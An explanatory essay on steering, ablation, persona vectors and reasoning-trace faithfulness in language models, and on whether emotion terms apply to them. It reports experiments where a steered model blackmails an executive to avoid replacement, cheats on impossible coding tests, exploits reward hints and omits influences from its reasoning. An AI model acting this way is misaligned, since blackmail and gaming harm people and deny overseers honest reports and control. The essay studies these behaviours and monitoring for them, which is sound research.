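$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to a length of 1. In the two-number example, steering the activation (2.5, 4) with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (3.5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). The first number averaged 1 in calm texts, so ablation has pushed it below the average for calm texts. If the model then behaves oddly, this may be because its activations are unlike any it normally has.

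Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated company. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that it is due to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair.

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or towards "calm" | 0% |

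The added vector was only 5% as long as a typical activation. In a second experiment, the model had to write code to pass impossible tests. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

These results show that the pattern affects behaviour. They also show why the exact label matters. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. A coder who combined nervousness and desperation under the label "anxious" would therefore merge two patterns with opposite effects on blackmail. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant.

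Steering towards an emotion can also change what a model does without making its text sound emotional. In one coding task, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat every time, compared with 30% of the time without steering, but its reasoning showed no sign of desperation. Someone labelling the transcript would be right to say that it didn't sound desperate. The fourth claim can therefore be true when the first is false, and a low score for emotional language doesn't show that emotion-related patterns are inactive.

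Researchers need to compare a direction with others, because adding any large vector might change the output. Xing and colleagues added emotion directions while models processed photographs of faces. The models became much more likely to answer with the matching emotion, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. In one model, steering changed the emotion it named for 47% of images and the gender it named for 2%. *Don't Ask* (2026) used an outside judge to compare pairs of replies steered in opposite directions. Stronger steering made the judge more likely to pick the intended reply in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

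Steering can also damage the text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the condition all agreed that moving activations between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. A judge that scored only anger might count the garbled text as a success.

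A successful result also doesn't show that the researchers have found the only direction for a trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that weren't built to control sycophancy. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a dedicated direction in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although the role directions were quite different from the dedicated one. Similarly, if steering towards "calm" makes replies sound less anxious, steering towards "experienced pilot" might do the same.

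The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers found the intervention. Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to shift activations in directions that made the model name a chosen emotion. The share of English texts that Llama 3.1 8B labelled with the target emotion rose from 9% to 83%, and for fear from 7% to 68%. This shows that the model's emotion labels are easy to control, but it is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses those directions, because the training rewarded any change that produced the target word.

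Removing directions from a model (ablation) is a better test of whether it ordinarily uses them. Xing and colleagues found that removing the space spanned by their six directions made the models much worse at recognising emotions in faces than removing a random space of the same size did. Zhang and colleagues found their reasoning patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few of its 2,048 learned directions. Removing the directions associated with reflection made reflection rarer across several tasks and, in their main example, shortened the reasoning without changing the answer.

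If ablating a direction has no effect, the model may still have the same information elsewhere. Reichman and colleagues tested how well single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B distinguished each of six basic emotions from the others. On average, 75% of the neurons in a layer passed a strict threshold, although only 48% did so for fear. Removing one direction could leave much of this widely spread information in place.

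Steering and ablation provide the kind of evidence that the causal account of validity requires, because they test whether an internal attribute produces the scores. To connect this evidence to the moderator passage, a researcher would need to show that the "anxious" pattern is normally more active when tools fail, and that removing it makes the replies sound less anxious.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the difference of averages to character traits such as sycophancy and called the results persona vectors. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They told each model to express a trait in one set of replies and avoid it in another, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. An LLM judge scored the steered replies from 0 to 100.

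A trait is *natural* if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points at full steering strength. It is *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points, and *intractable* if it starts below 70 and its score barely changes, or if the method fails. All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Of the 19 general traits, such as neuroticism and sarcasm, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and seven were steerable in gpt-oss-20b.

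Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly affects traits that depart from a model's defaults. The scale may account for part of this, because a trait that starts at 95 out of 100 can't gain more than 5 points. Steering a model away from its default traits would be a fairer test of whether those traits can change. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models under study. Its scores followed the same trends as GPT-4.1 mini's on a third model, but only for three traits.

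Failing to find a direction for a trait is weak evidence that a model lacks one. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies, so there were no activations from such replies to average into an "evil" direction. But a direction taken from a fine-tuned copy still made gpt-oss-20b express the trait when added to its activations. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's reasoning.

Readings along persona vectors are also more accurate for some traits than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared them with how strongly a set of system prompts expressed each trait. The readings accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in empathy, formality and three other traits, but about 56% in sycophancy and 34% in hallucination. A developer who displayed every reading on a similar-looking dial would mislead users about how accurate some of them are.

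### Whether reasoning traces mention what influenced the answer

Reasoning traces seem to be a simpler way to learn about a model's internal processes. To test whether they are faithful, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced its answer, and a faithful trace should show this.

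In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a long trace is not evidence that the model disclosed the hint. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

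Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The models changed their answers because of a hint in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Across all the models, opinions attributed to the user were among the hints acknowledged least often, at 53.9%.

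The rates also depend on how researchers decide that a trace "acknowledges" a hint, so newer models may not explain the higher figures. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods barely agreed beyond chance (kappa = 0.06). A trace that reads "the user suggests C, but let me check" mentions the hint without indicating that it affected the answer, and researchers have to specify in the codebook whether that counts. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case leaving the hint out of the trace would be accurate.

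About 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers contained acknowledgements, according to a keyword count. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence internally and then suppress it. But the trace is also output text, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for an explanation of how the model reached it. The comparison shows that people who read only the answer miss most of the acknowledgements.

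A trace that mentions an influence can be very useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can help people monitor models even if they don't fully match the computation behind them. But a trace that never mentions pressure doesn't show that pressure had no effect. Claude's calm-sounding reasoning under "desperate" steering is an example.

### From an internal pattern to a mental state

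The fifth claim depends on what anxiety is. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, separates three questions: what a state feels like, what causal role it plays, and how it relates to other states. Steering gives evidence about the second. Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that internal emotion concepts cause it to behave somewhat like a person with that emotion. They explicitly make no claim about feelings.

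In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even this goes too far. In their view, fear changes what a person says, but it also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act throughout an episode. They find no such changes in Claude and suggest that the researchers have found representations of emotion *concepts*. They don't require a body or conscious feeling for emotion, but they want evidence of sustained changes across several parts of the system.

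Goldenberg and Gross's standard is reasonable and testable. They say that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but a transformer uses its activations to compute how strongly it attends to each earlier word, so steering those activations could in principle narrow its attention. An experiment could steer a model towards "afraid" and measure whether it attends more to threatening passages, and whether the change lasts after the steering stops.

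They also object that brain studies find no consistent signature for each human emotion, which makes a single "fear" vector look more like a stored meaning. This objection challenges the interpretation more than the data. Averaging activations always produces one vector, however much the individual cases differ, so the method couldn't have revealed the variability they expect.

A model can also carry an internal pattern that its outputs don't mention. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" direction into models and asked them to report their state. The models did not report pain, although a probe at the injection point could distinguish pain from sadness at least 98.2% of the time. The probe's success is unsurprising, since the researchers had put that difference there. The experiment can't settle whether the models failed to report a state or had none to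 report.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues instead describe a chatbot as playing a role, or more exactly as maintaining many possible characters and continuing the text as one of them might. On this account, calling the assistant "anxious" is like calling a character in a novel anxious. This account fits well with the findings that the same patterns apply to users, fictional people and the assistant, and that these patterns are broadly similar before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant.

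Sofroniew and colleagues accept most of this but reject the conclusion that the emotions are "just" role-play and therefore unimportant. Unlike a novelist's desperate character, an assistant with access to a mailbox can send an email. If representing the assistant as desperate makes blackmail more likely, people who deploy the model need to know.

Zare agrees that the internal patterns have causal effects but denies that they amount to character. An account of character has to explain why an emotional episode belongs to an agent and fits its lasting dispositions. Zare argues that an episode can do so only if the system has a body, or something like one, to regulate, so that outcomes are good or bad *for* the system. The system also needs continuity over time and a model of itself that ties its history to stable values. A burst of "panicked" activity over a missing username meets none of these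 conditions, so even if it counted as functional anxiety, it wouldn't make Claude an anxious character.

Zare also applies four published standards for representations in language models. Interventions give good evidence that emotion patterns affect output, but researchers have tested less thoroughly whether the patterns stay consistent when the wording changes and whether they work across subjects. The fourth standard, accuracy, has no direct equivalent for emotions, because an emotion is appropriate or inappropriate rather than true or false.

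Some will find Zare's conditions too demanding, and Zare doesn't claim to prove that no other design could have character. Psychologists can call a tendency a trait without settling whether it belongs to an integrated self. Showing that a model reliably sounds anxious when tools fail requires only the evidence for the second claim.

### Are mentalistic terms worth using?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such psychological terms as useful. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves best by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, whatever its circuits are like. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Under it, researchers can say that a model is anxious, but only where the description improves their predictions. A questionnaire score that doesn't predict behaviour fails this test, while the label "desperate" predicted behaviour fairly well in the blackmail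 and coding experiments.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues are more suspicious of such language in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on whether AI systems scheme against people with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that AI researchers risk the same mistakes. Their warning applies well to the moderator passage and to quotations from dramatic transcripts. It applies less to changes in blackmail rates under controlled steering, although the names of the steering directions still come from human psychology.

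Those who find the terms useful cite practical applications. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring deployed models for unusually strong "desperate" readings and checking the output more closely when these occur. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, thinks the experiments support a kind of psychiatric monitoring of language models. Such a monitor would need good predictive validity on new tasks, but the model wouldn't have to feel anything for it to work.

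Sofroniew and colleagues also warn against training a model simply to stop sounding distressed. The model might learn to hide the pattern while the pattern still affected its behaviour. Coders would then find less anxiety in the text, but the label would be a worse guide to the model's internal state.

To test the emotion vocabulary fairly, researchers could have people predict what each direction does before they see the results. One group would get the emotion names, and another would get plain summaries, without emotion words, of the texts that activate each direction. The names would also have to help people predict the surprising cases, including "nervous", where less of the emotion led to more blackmail. If both groups predicted equally well, researchers could drop the emotion words without making predictions worse.
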